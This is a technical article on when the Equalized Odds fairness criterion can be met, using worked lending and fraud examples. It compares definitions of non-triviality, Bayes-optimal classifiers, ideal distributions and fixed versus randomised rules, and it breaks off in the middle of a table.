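# When Equalized Odds can be met: features, labels and the limits of group-wise fairness

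## Equalized Odds and what counts as meeting it

Equalized Odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are rules or programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan. A classifier meets it when people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a yes, whichever group they belong to. Some papers call this condition "error-rate balance". Equalized Odds is one of the most common statistical definitions of fairness in machine learning, and unequal error rates were central to the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

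In a hypothetical example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and an auditor knows whether each applicant would repay, including those the lender refused.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Group 1 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 63 |

The true-positive rate is the share of applicants approved among those who would repay. It is 0.8 in both groups (48 of 60 in group 0 and 24 of 30 in group 1). The false-positive rate is the share approved among those who would default. It is 0.3 in group 0 (12 of 40) and 0.1 in group 1 (7 of 70). Applicants who would repay therefore have the same chance of approval in either group, but applicants who would default are three times as likely to be approved in group 0 as in group 1.

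Write A for the group, X for whatever else the lender knows about an applicant, Y for the true label (1 for repayment) and Ŷ for the prediction (1 for approval). Equalized Odds holds when Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. In other words, for people who share a true label, the group has no further bearing on the prediction. That definition covers labels and groups of any kind. With a yes-or-no label and two groups it comes down to two equations, in which the bar stands for "given":

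P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

The upper equation requires equal true-positive rates, and the lower one requires equal false-positive rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only the upper equation. The lender in the table meets equal opportunity but fails Equalized Odds. It would have met both if it had approved 4 future defaulters in group 0 instead of 12.

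An auditor can check all this from the eight counts in the table, without looking at the features or how the rule works. Whether the lender could have picked out those eight extra defaulters, however, depends on what it could infer from X about repayment in each group.

### Where the criterion came from

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave both criteria their present names in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, but the ideas are older. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) found equal true-positive rates in Nancy Cole's 1973 work on educational and employment tests, and equality of both rates in a 1976 article by Petersen and Novick. Darlington had already considered a version for correlations in 1971, which requires group and test score to be uncorrelated once the true outcome is held fixed. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that several of these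 writers, including Petersen and Novick, defined the criteria to set out the possibilities, without recommending them.

Hardt and colleagues argued against demographic parity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of every group. Their first objection was that equal shares can hide very unequal treatment. Our lender could approve 30 creditworthy applicants from group 0 and 30 future defaulters from group 1. Its selection rates would match at 30%, but no creditworthy applicant in group 1 would get a loan. Hardt and colleagues thought this could happen without ill will when a lender has little data on one group.

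Their other objection is that demographic parity limits accuracy when the base rate, the share of positive labels, differs between groups. Base rates here are 0.6 in group 0, 0.3 in group 1 and 0.45 overall. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 of the 100 people in group 0 and 30 of the 100 in group 1, which demographic parity forbids. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) states more generally that the gap between a perfect classifier's selection rates equals the gap between the base rates. To close it, our lender would have to refuse 30 good applicants in group 0, approve 30 bad ones in group 1, or do some of each. Any of these means at least 30 mistakes in 200 decisions, so demographic parity caps accuracy at 85%, however good the lender's information is.

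Equalized Odds has no such cap. A perfect classifier meets it because its true-positive rate is 1 and its false-positive rate is 0 in every group. Hardt and colleagues also argued that their criterion becomes easier to meet as prediction improves, which gives the lender a reason to collect better data on everyone.

One might hope to have both criteria at once. When base rates differ, a short calculation shows the price. Let π₀ and π₁ be the base rates, and let both groups share a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, as Equalized Odds requires. The selection rate in group a is then πₐt + (1 − πₐ)f. Setting the two selection rates equal and subtracting gives

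(π₀ − π₁)(t − f) = 0,

so unequal base rates force t = f. The lender would then approve defaulters exactly as often as repayers, which is the result that *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) describes as a random classifier.

### The plane of error rates

Hardt and colleagues plot each group as a point, with its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true-positive rate on the vertical axis. Our lender's points are (0.3, 0.8) for group 0 and (0.1, 0.8) for group 1. Equalized Odds holds when the points coincide, and equal opportunity holds when they are at the same height. Perfect prediction puts a group at the top left corner, (0, 1), refusing everyone puts it at (0, 0), and approving everyone puts it at (1, 1).

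On the diagonal between those last two corners, t = f. A yes is then equally likely for positives and negatives in the group, so the decision carries no information about the label. Points below the diagonal are worse than guessing but still informative, because a lender who reversed every decision would move from (f, t) to (1 − f, 1 − t), which is above the diagonal.

How far from the diagonal a group can get depends on its features. Suppose that the lender knows one thing about each applicant, whether he or she has a steady income, and that the people it approved are exactly those who do. The likelihood ratio of a feature value measures how many times more probable that value is among a group's positives than among its negatives:

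P(X = x | A = a, Y = 1) / P(X = x | A = a, Y = 0).

The likelihood ratio for a steady income is 0.8/0.3, about 2.7, in group 0 and 0.8/0.1 = 8 in group 1. For no steady income, it is 0.2/0.7, about 0.29, in group 0 and 0.2/0.9, about 0.22, in group 1. In the plane, the ratio for a steady income is the slope of the line from the bottom left corner to the group's point, and the ratio for no steady income is the slope of the line from that point to the top right corner. A feature whose likelihood ratio is 1 at every value keeps the group on the diagonal.

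Base rates affect how likely a particular applicant is to repay, but nothing so far has depended on them. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment are the group's base-rate odds, π/(1 − π), times the likelihood ratio. For someone with a steady income in group 0, the odds are 1.5 × 2.67 = 4, which matches the 48 repayers and 12 defaulters in the table. In group 1, they are 24 to 7. Without a steady income, the odds fall to 12 to 28 in group 0 and 6 to 63 in group 1.

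The most accurate classifier, called the Bayes classifier, approves an applicant whenever those odds exceed 1, or equivalently whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π. No other rule with the same information makes fewer mistakes on average, because this one gives each kind of applicant the answer that is right more often. Here it approves applicants with steady incomes and refuses the rest in both groups, so the table already shows its decisions. They are right in 163 of 200 cases, or 81.5%, and they violate Equalized Odds.

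### Three meanings of "non-trivial"

A lender who refuses everyone satisfies Equalized Odds, because the true and false positive rates are 0 in every group. A lender who approves everyone also satisfies it, since both rates are 1. So does a lender who ignores the application and approves each person with probability c, which makes both rates c in every group. Any lender can therefore reach every point on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, whatever the population. This means a compliant classifier always exists. Hardt and colleagues mention these predictors but set them aside and ask for a good one.

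Existence results therefore need a condition that excludes these cases. Authors usually call it "non-trivial", but they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

The weakest condition is that the output depends on the inputs. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, use it for numerical targets, such as the sum an applicant will repay. Their theorem guarantees a randomised predictor, which can use chance to choose its output, whose output is not independent of A and X taken together. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), which studies a different fairness criterion, similarly considers only nonconstant classifiers.

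A rule can depend on its inputs and meet Equalized Odds but still be worthless. Suppose that the lender numbers applications at random and approves the even ones. The decision is a deterministic function of the input, yet half the repayers and half the defaulters in each group get a loan. Both groups therefore have true and false positive rates of 0.5, which meets Equalized Odds. For a numerical target, forecasting repayments from the last two digits of the application number would also meet the criterion and be worthless.

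A stricter condition is that the prediction carries information about the true label, meaning that the true-positive and false-positive rates differ. We call such a classifier informative. Tang and Zhang use the same word, "non-trivial", for this condition when they discuss yes-or-no labels. In their proof for that case, the two rates differ by at least some fixed positive amount in every group.

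The words "in every group" matter because rates for the whole population can make a classifier look informative when it only separates the groups. Suppose the lender approved all of group 0 and none of group 1. Across the whole population, it would approve 60 of 90 repayers and 40 of 110 defaulters, rates of about 0.67 and 0.36. Within each group, however, the two rates are equal. Both are 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, at opposite ends of the diagonal, so the decision depends only on the applicant's group. Equalized Odds rules this out because the groups have different rates. When a classifier meets Equalized Odds, all groups share one pair of rates and the whole population has the same pair, so the population rates also show whether the classifier is informative within each group.

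The strictest of the three conditions comes from Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2023), in *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity*, who took it over from earlier work on privacy. They call a classifier non-trivial only if it is more accurate than any constant one. The best constant answer is the commoner label, and so the accuracy to beat is

τ = max{P(Y = 0), P(Y = 1)}.

A coin flip between the two constant answers cannot raise τ, because its accuracy is an average of theirs. For the loans, τ is 110/200, or 55%, and the accuracy of the lender in the table is well above that.

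An informative classifier can have accuracy below τ. Suppose a bank screens 1,000 applications from each of two groups for fraud, and 100 in each group are fraudulent. In each group, it flags 60 of the fraudulent applications and 180 of the honest ones. Equalized Odds holds because both groups have a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. The flags are informative because a quarter of flagged applications are fraudulent, compared with a tenth of all applications. But the bank makes 220 mistakes per 1,000 applications, and it would have made only 100 if it had flagged none. Its accuracy is 78%, while τ is 90%.

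More generally, when the overall base rate π is below one half, a compliant classifier with a positive false-positive rate beats the best constant exactly when

t/f > (1 − π)/π.

In the fraud example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 9. When π is above one half, the condition becomes (1 − f)/(1 − t) > π/(1 − π), provided that t is below 1. The condition is therefore hard to meet when the outcome is rare or very common.

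The reverse implications do hold. A classifier on the diagonal is never more accurate than the better of the two constant classifiers, so a better-than-constant classifier must be informative. An informative classifier must depend on its inputs, because the result of a coin flip made without regard to the application is independent of repayment.

A classifier can fail the strictest condition and still be useful. The bank catches 60 frauds and raises 180 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs more than three times as much as a false alarm. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives an example of the reverse, where a forecast that a given person will not die in traffic next year is nearly always right but doesn't help in judging the risk. Failing to beat a constant prediction is a serious fault when both kinds of mistake are equally bad,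 and less serious when they are not.

Two results that look contradictory are compatible because they use "non-trivial" in different senses. Tang and Zhang prove that, under mild assumptions, a randomised classifier can always meet Equalized Odds non-trivially, which for yes-or-no labels means that its true and false positive rates differ. Pinzón and colleagues call a classifier non-trivial only if it is more accurate than the best constant guess. They prove that for some populations no classifier, randomised or fixed, can meet even equal opportunity non-trivially. In those populations, the classifier that Tang and Zhang guarantee is no more accurate than the best constant guess.

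### Unlimited data and finite samples

All the rates so far describe whole populations, but in practice a lender estimates them from a sample, which introduces error. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of repayers in both groups. If an auditor tests it on 50 repayers from each, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so a visible gap is likely even though the classifier complies. With 5,000 repayers from each group, the standard deviation falls to 0.8 points. More data tends to shrink this kind of gap, but it would not remove the lender's gap of 20 points in false-positive rates, which is a property of the population and the rule.

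Tang and Zhang make the same distinction between attainability (whether some predictor of a given type would have zero violation in the limit of unlimited data) and the error bounds that statisticians derive for finite samples. They worry that someone will deploy a supposedly fair system whose output is biased because no predictor of the chosen type can meet Equalized Odds. They warn that such discrimination is easy to overlook and hard to remove.

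Hardt and colleagues set aside sampling error, arguing that with two groups, a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no prediction, the criterion depends on only eight numbers, which can be estimated accurately from a sample if groups and labels are reasonably balanced. This is reasonable for checking a given classifier. Finding a good one is harder because it requires the probability of repayment for every combination of features, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

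Pinzón and colleagues show how much a sample can mislead such a search. They built an artificial population with 100 categories of applicant and drew 1,000 cases from it. The classifier that was most accurate in the sample was less accurate in the population than the one that looked best among those meeting equal opportunity. This could not happen if the classifiers were chosen with full knowledge of the population. Across 100 new samples of 2,500 cases each, the classifier chosen for accuracy alone was the more accurate of the two on average.

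## When the most accurate classifier already has equal error rates

In some populations, a lender that cares only about accuracy already meets Equalized Odds, so it loses no accuracy by complying. This happens whenever the features fully determine every label. It can also happen when they leave some labels uncertain, provided they are equally informative about both groups.

### Labels that the features settle

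If applicants with the same group and the same features always have the same label, the most accurate classifier makes no errors. It therefore satisfies Equalized Odds, however much the groups differ in base rate or features. Pinzón and colleagues call such a population deterministic, and they say that Hardt and colleagues preferred equal opportunity to demographic parity partly because equal opportunity is compatible with such a population.

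The argument fails when identical inputs can have different labels. Two loan applicants may give the same answers on a form, and then one loses a job and defaults. A fixed rule makes the same prediction for both, so it is wrong about one of them, and the rates of such errors need not be equal in the two groups.

Pinzón and colleagues prove this with populations in which everyone in group 0 is more likely to default than to repay, and everyone in group 1 is more likely to repay. For example, suppose half of each group has savings. In group 0, the chance of repayment is 0.4 with savings and 0.2 without, and in group 1 it is 0.8 with savings and 0.6 without. The most accurate classifier approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, so the true-positive rate is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0. If the lender instead randomises, approving each person with a probability equal to their chance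 of repaying, the rates are still unequal, at 0.71 in group 1 and 0.33 in group 0.

Nearly perfect prediction gives nearly equal error rates, but the possible gap depends on the base rate. If a classifier is wrong about a share ε of a group with base rate π, it misses at most ε/π of the positives and wrongly approves at most ε/(1 − π) of the negatives. With 2% errors and a base rate of 10%, the true-positive rate could be as low as 0.8. In another group with the same base rate and error rate, every error could be a false positive, which leaves the true-positive rate at 1. Hardt and colleagues are right that better prediction makes their criterion easier to meet, but when positives are rare, true-positive rates can still differ by 20 percentage points with 98% accuracy in both groups.

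### Features distributed alike given the label

Now suppose that the features leave some doubt about the label, but that repayers have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do defaulters (X is independent of A given Y). Any rule that uses only the features then meets Equalized Odds, as Tang and Zhang point out for numerical targets. For yes-or-no labels, the true-positive rate is the probability that a positive has feature values that lead to approval, and the false-positive rate is the probability that a negative does. Both rates are therefore the same in the two groups.

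The most accurate classifier may still have unequal error rates, because it also takes account of base rates. Suppose two groups of 100 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.8, and in each group 80% of positives and 30% of negatives have some yes-or-no feature.

| | Positives with the feature | Positives without it | Negatives with the feature | Negatives without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
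| Group 1 | 64 | 16 | 6 | 14 |

In group 0, the most accurate classifier approves the people with the feature and classifies 75 of the 100 people correctly. In group 1, positives outnumber negatives even among people without the feature, by 16 to 14, so the classifier approves everyone and is correct for 80. Its overall accuracy is 77.5%, but the two groups have different true-positive rates (0.8 and 1) and false-positive rates (0.3 and 1).

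A lender that follows the feature in both groups has rates of 0.8 and 0.3 in each, so it complies. It is right about 75 people in group 0 and 78 in group 1, or 76.5% overall. No compliant classifier is more accurate, because both groups have the same attainable region and this is its best point for the population as a whole. Complying lowers accuracy by a net one percentage point but changes 30 decisions. The lender now refuses 14 more people who would default and 16 more who would repay.

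The loss of accuracy can be much larger. Hardt and colleagues describe a score, such as one based on a driving record, that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. This holds in both groups, but their base rates are about 0.88 and 0.12. The most accurate classifier approves scores above −1 in the group with the higher base rate and above 1 in the other. Its true-positive rate is 0.98 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, its false-positive rate is 0.5 in the first and 0.02 in the second, and it is 92% accurate. The best classifier that meets equalized odds approves scores above 0 in both groups, which lowers accuracy to 84%.

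The most accurate classifier can satisfy Equalized Odds even when base rates differ. With the yes-or-no feature above, it predicts yes exactly when the feature is yes in any group whose base rate is between 3/11 and 7/9, or roughly 27% and 78%. If the base rates were 50% and 70%, it would use this rule in both groups and satisfy Equalized Odds with no loss of accuracy.

That result depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a default costs three times as much as a good loan earns, the lender should approve only people whose chance of repaying is above 75%. Among people with the feature, this chance is 73% in group 0 and 86% in group 1. The best rule would then approve nobody in group 0 but everyone with the feature in group 1, so it would no longer satisfy Equalized Odds.

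### When the best classifier complies whatever the costs

A stronger condition removes this dependence on costs. Let η be the probability that a person is positive, given their group and features. Whatever the relative cost of the two mistakes, the best classifier approves everyone whose η is above some threshold, which is one half when the costs are equal. The true-positive rate is the share of positives above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives above it. The best classifier therefore satisfies Equalized Odds at every threshold exactly when the two groups' positives have the same distribution of η, and so do their negatives. A lender interested only in accuracy just needs the shares above one half to match between groups, among positives and among negatives.

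If the features determine the label, the condition holds, because η is 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative. Otherwise, the condition requires equal base rates. Suppose a value of η between 0 and 1 occurs in both groups. Under the condition, equal shares of the two groups' positives have this value, and so do equal shares of their negatives, so its likelihood ratio is the same in both groups. The odds of a positive label are also the same, because η is the same. Since these odds are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, the base rates must be equal. This is one form of the well-known result that, when base rates differ, an imperfect predictor cannot have both equal error rates and predictions that are equally reliable in every group. Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2022) connect this result with the debate over COMPAS.

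When base rates are equal, the most accurate classifier has equal error rates if, for each label, the likelihood ratio of the features has the same distribution in both groups. The features themselves can be distributed quite differently.

### Ideal distributions

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, call a population's distribution "ideal" if the best classifier is exactly fair for every choice of costs. They work out what this means for equal opportunity when the only feature is a number with a normal distribution. Let μ₁ₐ and σ₁ₐ be its mean and standard deviation among the positives of group a, and μ₀ₐ and σ₀ₐ the same among the negatives. The distribution is ideal if and only if these three quantities are equal across the groups:

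- (μ₀ₐ − μ₁ₐ)/σ₁ₐ, the gap between the two means in units of the positives' standard deviation
- σ₁ₐ/σ₀ₐ, the ratio of the standard deviations
- πₐ, the base rate.

The gap has to match in size but not in direction. If high scores indicate repayment in one group and low scores indicate it equally well in the other, the best classifier can approve applicants with high scores in the first group and low scores in the second, with the same error rates in both.

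Suppose that half of each group would repay. In group 1, test scores average 60 for repayers and 50 for defaulters, with a standard deviation of 10. In group 0, they average 75 and 70, with a standard deviation of 5. The two averages are one standard deviation apart in both groups, so the distribution is ideal. The most accurate classifier approves scores above 55 in group 1 and above 72.5 in group 0, and both groups have a true-positive rate of 0.69 and a false-positive rate of 0.31. If the standard deviation in group 0 were 10 instead, its rates would be 0.60 and 0.40.

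Sharma and colleagues state this result for equal opportunity, but their proof matches the distribution of η among negatives as well as positives, so it also covers Equalized Odds. If η is never zero, equal opportunity at every threshold implies Equalized Odds at every threshold. The average of 1/η over a group's positives is then 1/π, where π is the group's base rate. If η has the same distribution among the positives of both groups, their base rates are therefore equal, and Bayes' rule makes the distributions among negatives equal too.

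In an earlier paper, *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) used a looser test. They assumed equal base rates and measured how well the features separate positives from negatives in each group. Their measure, Chernoff information, approximates the best classifier's error on a logarithmic scale. They found that equal opportunity reduces accuracy when one group's labels are less separable, and they attributed such differences to noisier data about disadvantaged groups. But they measured fairness on the same approximate scale, and equal separability does not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose that 80% of positives and 30% of negatives have a feature in one group, and 70% and 20% have it in the other. Chernoff information is the same in both groups, and with base rates of one half the best classifier is 75% accurate in both, but the true-positive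 rates are 80% and 70%.

### Altering data to reach an ideal distribution

When a population's distribution is not ideal, Sharma and colleagues look for the nearest ideal one. They measure distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the version they call "affirmative action", they change only the features of the disadvantaged group, which makes the search easy. They can also change both groups, which requires a harder numerical search. Both versions start from equal base rates, which can be arranged beforehand by reweighting the records.

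In the test-score example with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, group 0 is less separable. In the nearest ideal distribution that changes only group 0, its repayers average about 77.2 instead of 75, its defaulters average about 67.8 instead of 70, and its standard deviation is about 9.5. The best classifier on this distribution has a true positive rate of 0.69 and a false positive rate of 0.31 in both groups.

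Real applicants, however, still have their old scores. The cutoff in group 0 is 72.5 both before and after the change, so a classifier trained on the altered data would make the same decisions about them, with a true-positive rate of 0.60 in group 0 and 0.69 in group 1. Sharma and colleagues prove that the gap between these rates is at most the square root of eight times the divergence. Here that limit is 0.33, well above the actual gap of 0.09. They state this guarantee only for equal opportunity, as they do their method for several features at once.

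The transformation that Sharma and colleagues describe is hard to apply to new applicants, because it uses different coefficients for positives and negatives, and nobody knows a new applicant's label. A transformation based only on features and group cannot make the best possible classifier more accurate, because the lender could already make any resulting decision from the original features. It may still help a simpler classifier that uses those features badly. To make a group's labels more separable, the lender needs new information, and Dutta and colleagues derive a condition under which collecting more features provides it.

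Sharma and colleagues tested their method on a language model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts text. They used Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to represent short biographies, and trained classifiers to predict each person's profession from these representations. The method reduced the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates in every profession, often at least as much as two earlier methods did. Accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.79 with all the methods. This is good evidence that the gaps can shrink without much loss of accuracy, but only for equal opportunity.

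Their other experiment measured joy in generated text rather than error rates. They asked a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to write angry film reviews, added numbers to its representations to make the reviews more joyful, and had GPT-4.1 score the results for joy. The adjustment worked less well for horror films than for comedies. Moving the horror adjustment part of the way towards its "ideal" version made the horror reviews more joyful, but moving it too far made the adjustment less effective. Sharma and colleagues also asked for coherence scores but found them too erratic to use, so the experiment does not show whether the more joyful reviews still made sense.

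When a population is not ideal, we can still estimate how much accuracy would be lost by requiring fairness. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, do this from each person's group and estimated η, without the features themselves. On census data, with η estimated by a standard statistical model, the lowest error they calculated for each level of unfairness was below that of every fairness method they tested. Their estimates cover demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not Equalized Odds.

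## One yes-or-no feature and a fixed decision rule

When the most accurate classifier has unequal error rates, a lender needs another rule to meet Equalized Odds. The smallest case worth studying has two groups and one yes-or-no feature, which makes four kinds of applicant. A fixed rule gives the same answer to everyone of the same kind, so the lender has only 2⁴ = 16 rules and can check them all. Tang and Zhang give two populations of this kind. In one, a fixed rule meets Equalized Odds with 75% accuracy. In the other, the only fixed rules that meet it are approving everyone and approving no one.

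### The condition for fixed rules

Both results follow from a theorem that covers any number of groups and feature values, as long as every group contains people with each label. Let Sₐ be the set of feature values that a rule accepts in group a. The rule meets Equalized Odds when, for each label y, the total

Σ P(X = x | A = a, Y = y), summed over the values x in Sₐ,

is the same in every group.

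For y = 1, this total is the group's true-positive rate, and for y = 0 it is the false-positive rate, so the condition is Equalized Odds rewritten for fixed rules. The lender has little room to adjust these rates, because each feature value accounts for some share of the group's positives and some share of its negatives, and the lender must include both shares in full or neither. To comply, it needs a set of values for each group whose shares add up to the same two totals across groups.

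Tang and Zhang also require that each answer go to somebody in every group. This wrongly excludes the constant rules, which satisfy Equalized Odds. Their proof goes wrong when it divides both sides of an equation by a group's rate of receiving some answer, which is invalid if that rate is 0. The condition is redundant for all other rules. If some people in one group get a yes, the rate of yeses there is above 0 for at least one label. Because the totals are equal, the rate for that label is also above 0 in every other group. The same argument works for a no.

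Tang and Zhang say that a rule will fail if its accepted set and the feature's probabilities are not "strictly coupled". They do not define the phrase, but the condition implies that the set the rule accepts in each group must fit that group's feature probabilities exactly enough for the totals to agree. They expect most rules to fail because a lender chooses its sets for accuracy, which does not make the totals agree. They use coupling to describe a relation between a rule and a population, but we can also call a population coupled if some informative fixed rule meets the condition in it.

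With one yes-or-no feature, it is easy to say which populations are coupled. Let tₐ be the share of positives in group a who have the feature, and fₐ the share of negatives who do. Apart from the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the constant rules reach, the lender can put the group at only two points in the plane of error rates: (fₐ, tₐ) by approving people with the feature, and (1 − fₐ, 1 − tₐ) by approving people without it. Leaving aside features that everyone or no one in a group has, a rule that is not constant can comply in only two situations:

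- f₀ = f₁ and t₀ = t₁, so that the feature is equally common in both groups given the label
- f₀ + f₁ = 1 and t₀ + t₁ = 1, so that having the feature in one group is exactly as common as lacking it in the other, among positives and among negatives.

Each situation requires two exact equalities. Equal opportunity requires only the equality for positives, t₀ = t₁ or t₀ + t₁ = 1. The lender in the opening example had t₀ = t₁ = 0.8 but f₀ = 0.3 and f₁ = 0.1, so among fixed rules, only the constant ones would have met Equalized Odds.

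### A coupled population

The two populations have the same groups and labels. Out of 1,000 people, group 0 has 400 positives and 200 negatives, and group 1 has 100 positives and 300 negatives. Half of all people are positive, so each constant rule is 50% accurate. In the coupled population, the feature is distributed as follows.

| | Positives with the feature | Positives without it | Negatives with the feature | Negatives without it |
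|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 320 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Group 1 | 20 | 80 | 210 | 90 |

In group 0, 80% of positives and 30% of negatives have the feature. In group 1, 80% of positives and 30% of negatives lack it. The feature is equally informative in both groups, but having it makes a positive label more likely in group 0 and less likely in group 1.

The next table covers all 16 rules. Each row is a choice of whom to approve in group 0, and each column is a choice for group 1. Each cell shows the rule's accuracy as a percentage and, in brackets, the gap between the groups in true-positive rate or false-positive rate, whichever is larger. A rule meets Equalized Odds when the number in brackets is 0.

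| Approved in group 0 | No one in group 1 | Group 1 with the feature | Group 1 without it | Everyone in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 50% (0) | 31% (0.7) | 49% (0.8) | 30% (1) |
| With the feature | 76% (0.8) | 57% (0.6) | 75% (0) | 56% (0.7) |
| Without it | 44% (0.7) | 25% (0) | 43% (0.6) | 24% (0.8) |
| Everyone | 70% (1) | 51% (0.8) | 69% (0.7) | 50% (0) |

Four rules satisfy Equalized Odds. Two make the same decision for everyone. The useful one approves people with the feature in group 0 and people without it in group 1, that is, everyone for whom X differs from A. Both groups have a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a true-positive rate of 0.8, and the rule is 75% accurate. The fourth rule reverses each of these decisions, so its rates are also equal across groups (0.7 for false positives and 0.2 for true positives), but it is only 25% accurate.

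The most accurate of the 16 rules approves only the people in group 0 who have the feature, and it is 76% accurate. It refuses the 170 people in group 1 without the feature because 90 of them are negative and 80 are positive. To meet Equalized Odds, the lender has to approve those 170 people. This turns 80 wrong refusals into correct approvals and 90 correct refusals into wrong approvals, which lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

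Tang and Zhang check this example with the reversed rule, which approves people for whom X equals A. They give its false-positive rate as 0.6, but their probabilities give 0.7. A rate of 0.6 would be correct for group 0 in their other population. The error does not affect the result, because the two groups have equal rates either way.

### An uncoupled population

Tang and Zhang get the other population by changing only two numbers, both in group 0. There, 60% of positives now have the feature instead of 80%, and 40% of negatives have it instead of 30%.

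| Approved in group 0 | No one in group 1 | Group 1 with the feature | Group 1 without it | Everyone in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 50% (0) | 31% (0.7) | 49% (0.8) | 30% (1) |
| With the feature | 66% (0.6) | 47% (0.4) | 65% (0.2) | 46% (0.6) |
| Without it | 54% (0.6) | 35% (0.2) | 53% (0.4) | 34% (0.6) |
| Everyone | 70% (1) | 51% (0.8) | 69% (0.7) | 50% (0) |

Now the only rules that satisfy Equalized Odds are approving everyone and approving no one, and each is right for 50% of people. The most accurate rule is right for 70%, but it approves all of group 0 and none of group 1, so the gaps between the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates are as large as possible.

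The nearest thing to a compliant and useful rule is again to approve people for whom X differs from A. It is 65% accurate. Its false-positive rate is 0.4 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, and its true-positive rate is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2. Tang and Zhang give no general lower bound on the gap when exact compliance is impossible, and they explain that it depends on the details of the population. For a single yes-or-no feature, however, the bound is easy to work out. If the lender uses the feature in both groups, the larger gap is at least the smaller of

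max(|f₀ − f₁|, |t₀ − t₁|) and max(|f₀ + f₁ − 1|, |t₀ + t₁ − 1|).

Here these are 0.4 and 0.2.

In this population, the feature carries information about the label in both groups, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in group 0 and about 0.29 in group 1. Dependence between feature and label is not enough for a fixed rule based on such a feature to satisfy Equalized Odds, because the rule can use only a fixed amount of the information in each group, and here the amounts differ. A randomised classifier can adjust the amount, and in this population it can satisfy Equalized Odds and still be informative.

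A good compliant rule can exist even when the most accurate rule looks only at the group, so ignoring the feature is not what causes the trouble. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) describes an example. Unlike Tang and Zhang's population, this one is coupled. Half the people are positive. The group matches the label for a share 1 − ε of people, and the feature matches it for a share 1 − 2ε, independently of the group once the label is known. With ε = 0.1, predicting from the group alone is 90% accurate and has gaps of 1. Predicting from the feature alone is 80% accurate and meets Equalized Odds, because the feature has the same distribution in both groups given the label.

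### What a simulation found

Tang and Zhang also simulated the uncoupled population ten times, with 500 people each time. They first fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, for accuracy alone. The resulting rule, which approves group 0 and refuses group 1, was 71% accurate, and its larger gap was 1.0. They then trained a fixed classifier with a penalty for unfairness and tuned it to make the gap as small as possible. It was 55% accurate, and its gap was still 0.34 on average. A randomised classifier with nearly the same accuracy, 54%, had a gap of only 0.03.

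The comparison shows the advantage of randomising, but it understates how well fixed rules can do. According to the table, a fixed rule can be 65% accurate with a gap of 0.2. The difference is probably due to the type of model. A logistic regression adds a weight for the group to a weight for the feature and approves people whose total is above a cutoff. Without an extra term for the combination of group and feature, it cannot approve exactly the people for whom X differs from A. The two totals for the people it should approve have the same sum as the two totals for the people it should refuse, so the first two cannot both be above the cutoff while the other two are both below it.

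If we remove that rule and its reverse, the smallest gap among the remaining non-constant rules is 0.4, and the better of the two rules with this gap is 53% accurate. These figures are close to the fixed classifier's. The same limitation matters in the coupled population, where such a model cannot express the only useful compliant rule. A lender could therefore wrongly conclude that its data do not allow Equalized Odds, when the limitation is in its model.

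### Features with more values

In both populations, a fixed rule must treat everyone with the same feature value alike. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows the same obstacle for demographic parity. In its example, everyone in the advantaged group has the same feature value, so a fixed rule must select all of that group or none of it. The disadvantaged group is split evenly between two values. The only fixed rules that select equal shares of both groups are those that select everyone or no one, and they are wrong half the time, whereas a classifier that selects half of the advantaged group at random has an error of 3/8.

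The difficulty is greatest when many people share a feature value. If the estimated chance of a positive label varies continuously, almost no one is exactly at the cutoff, and a fixed rule can be finely adjusted by moving the cutoff. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) makes the same distinction. If the distribution is not continuous, a sizeable share of people can be exactly at the cutoff, and the best fair classifier then has to randomise among them.

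Features with several values fall between these extremes. For a feature with k values, the lender can choose from 2ᵏ sets of values to accept in each group, so there are more chances for a match. Suppose the lender rates each applicant's credit history as good, fair or poor.

| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
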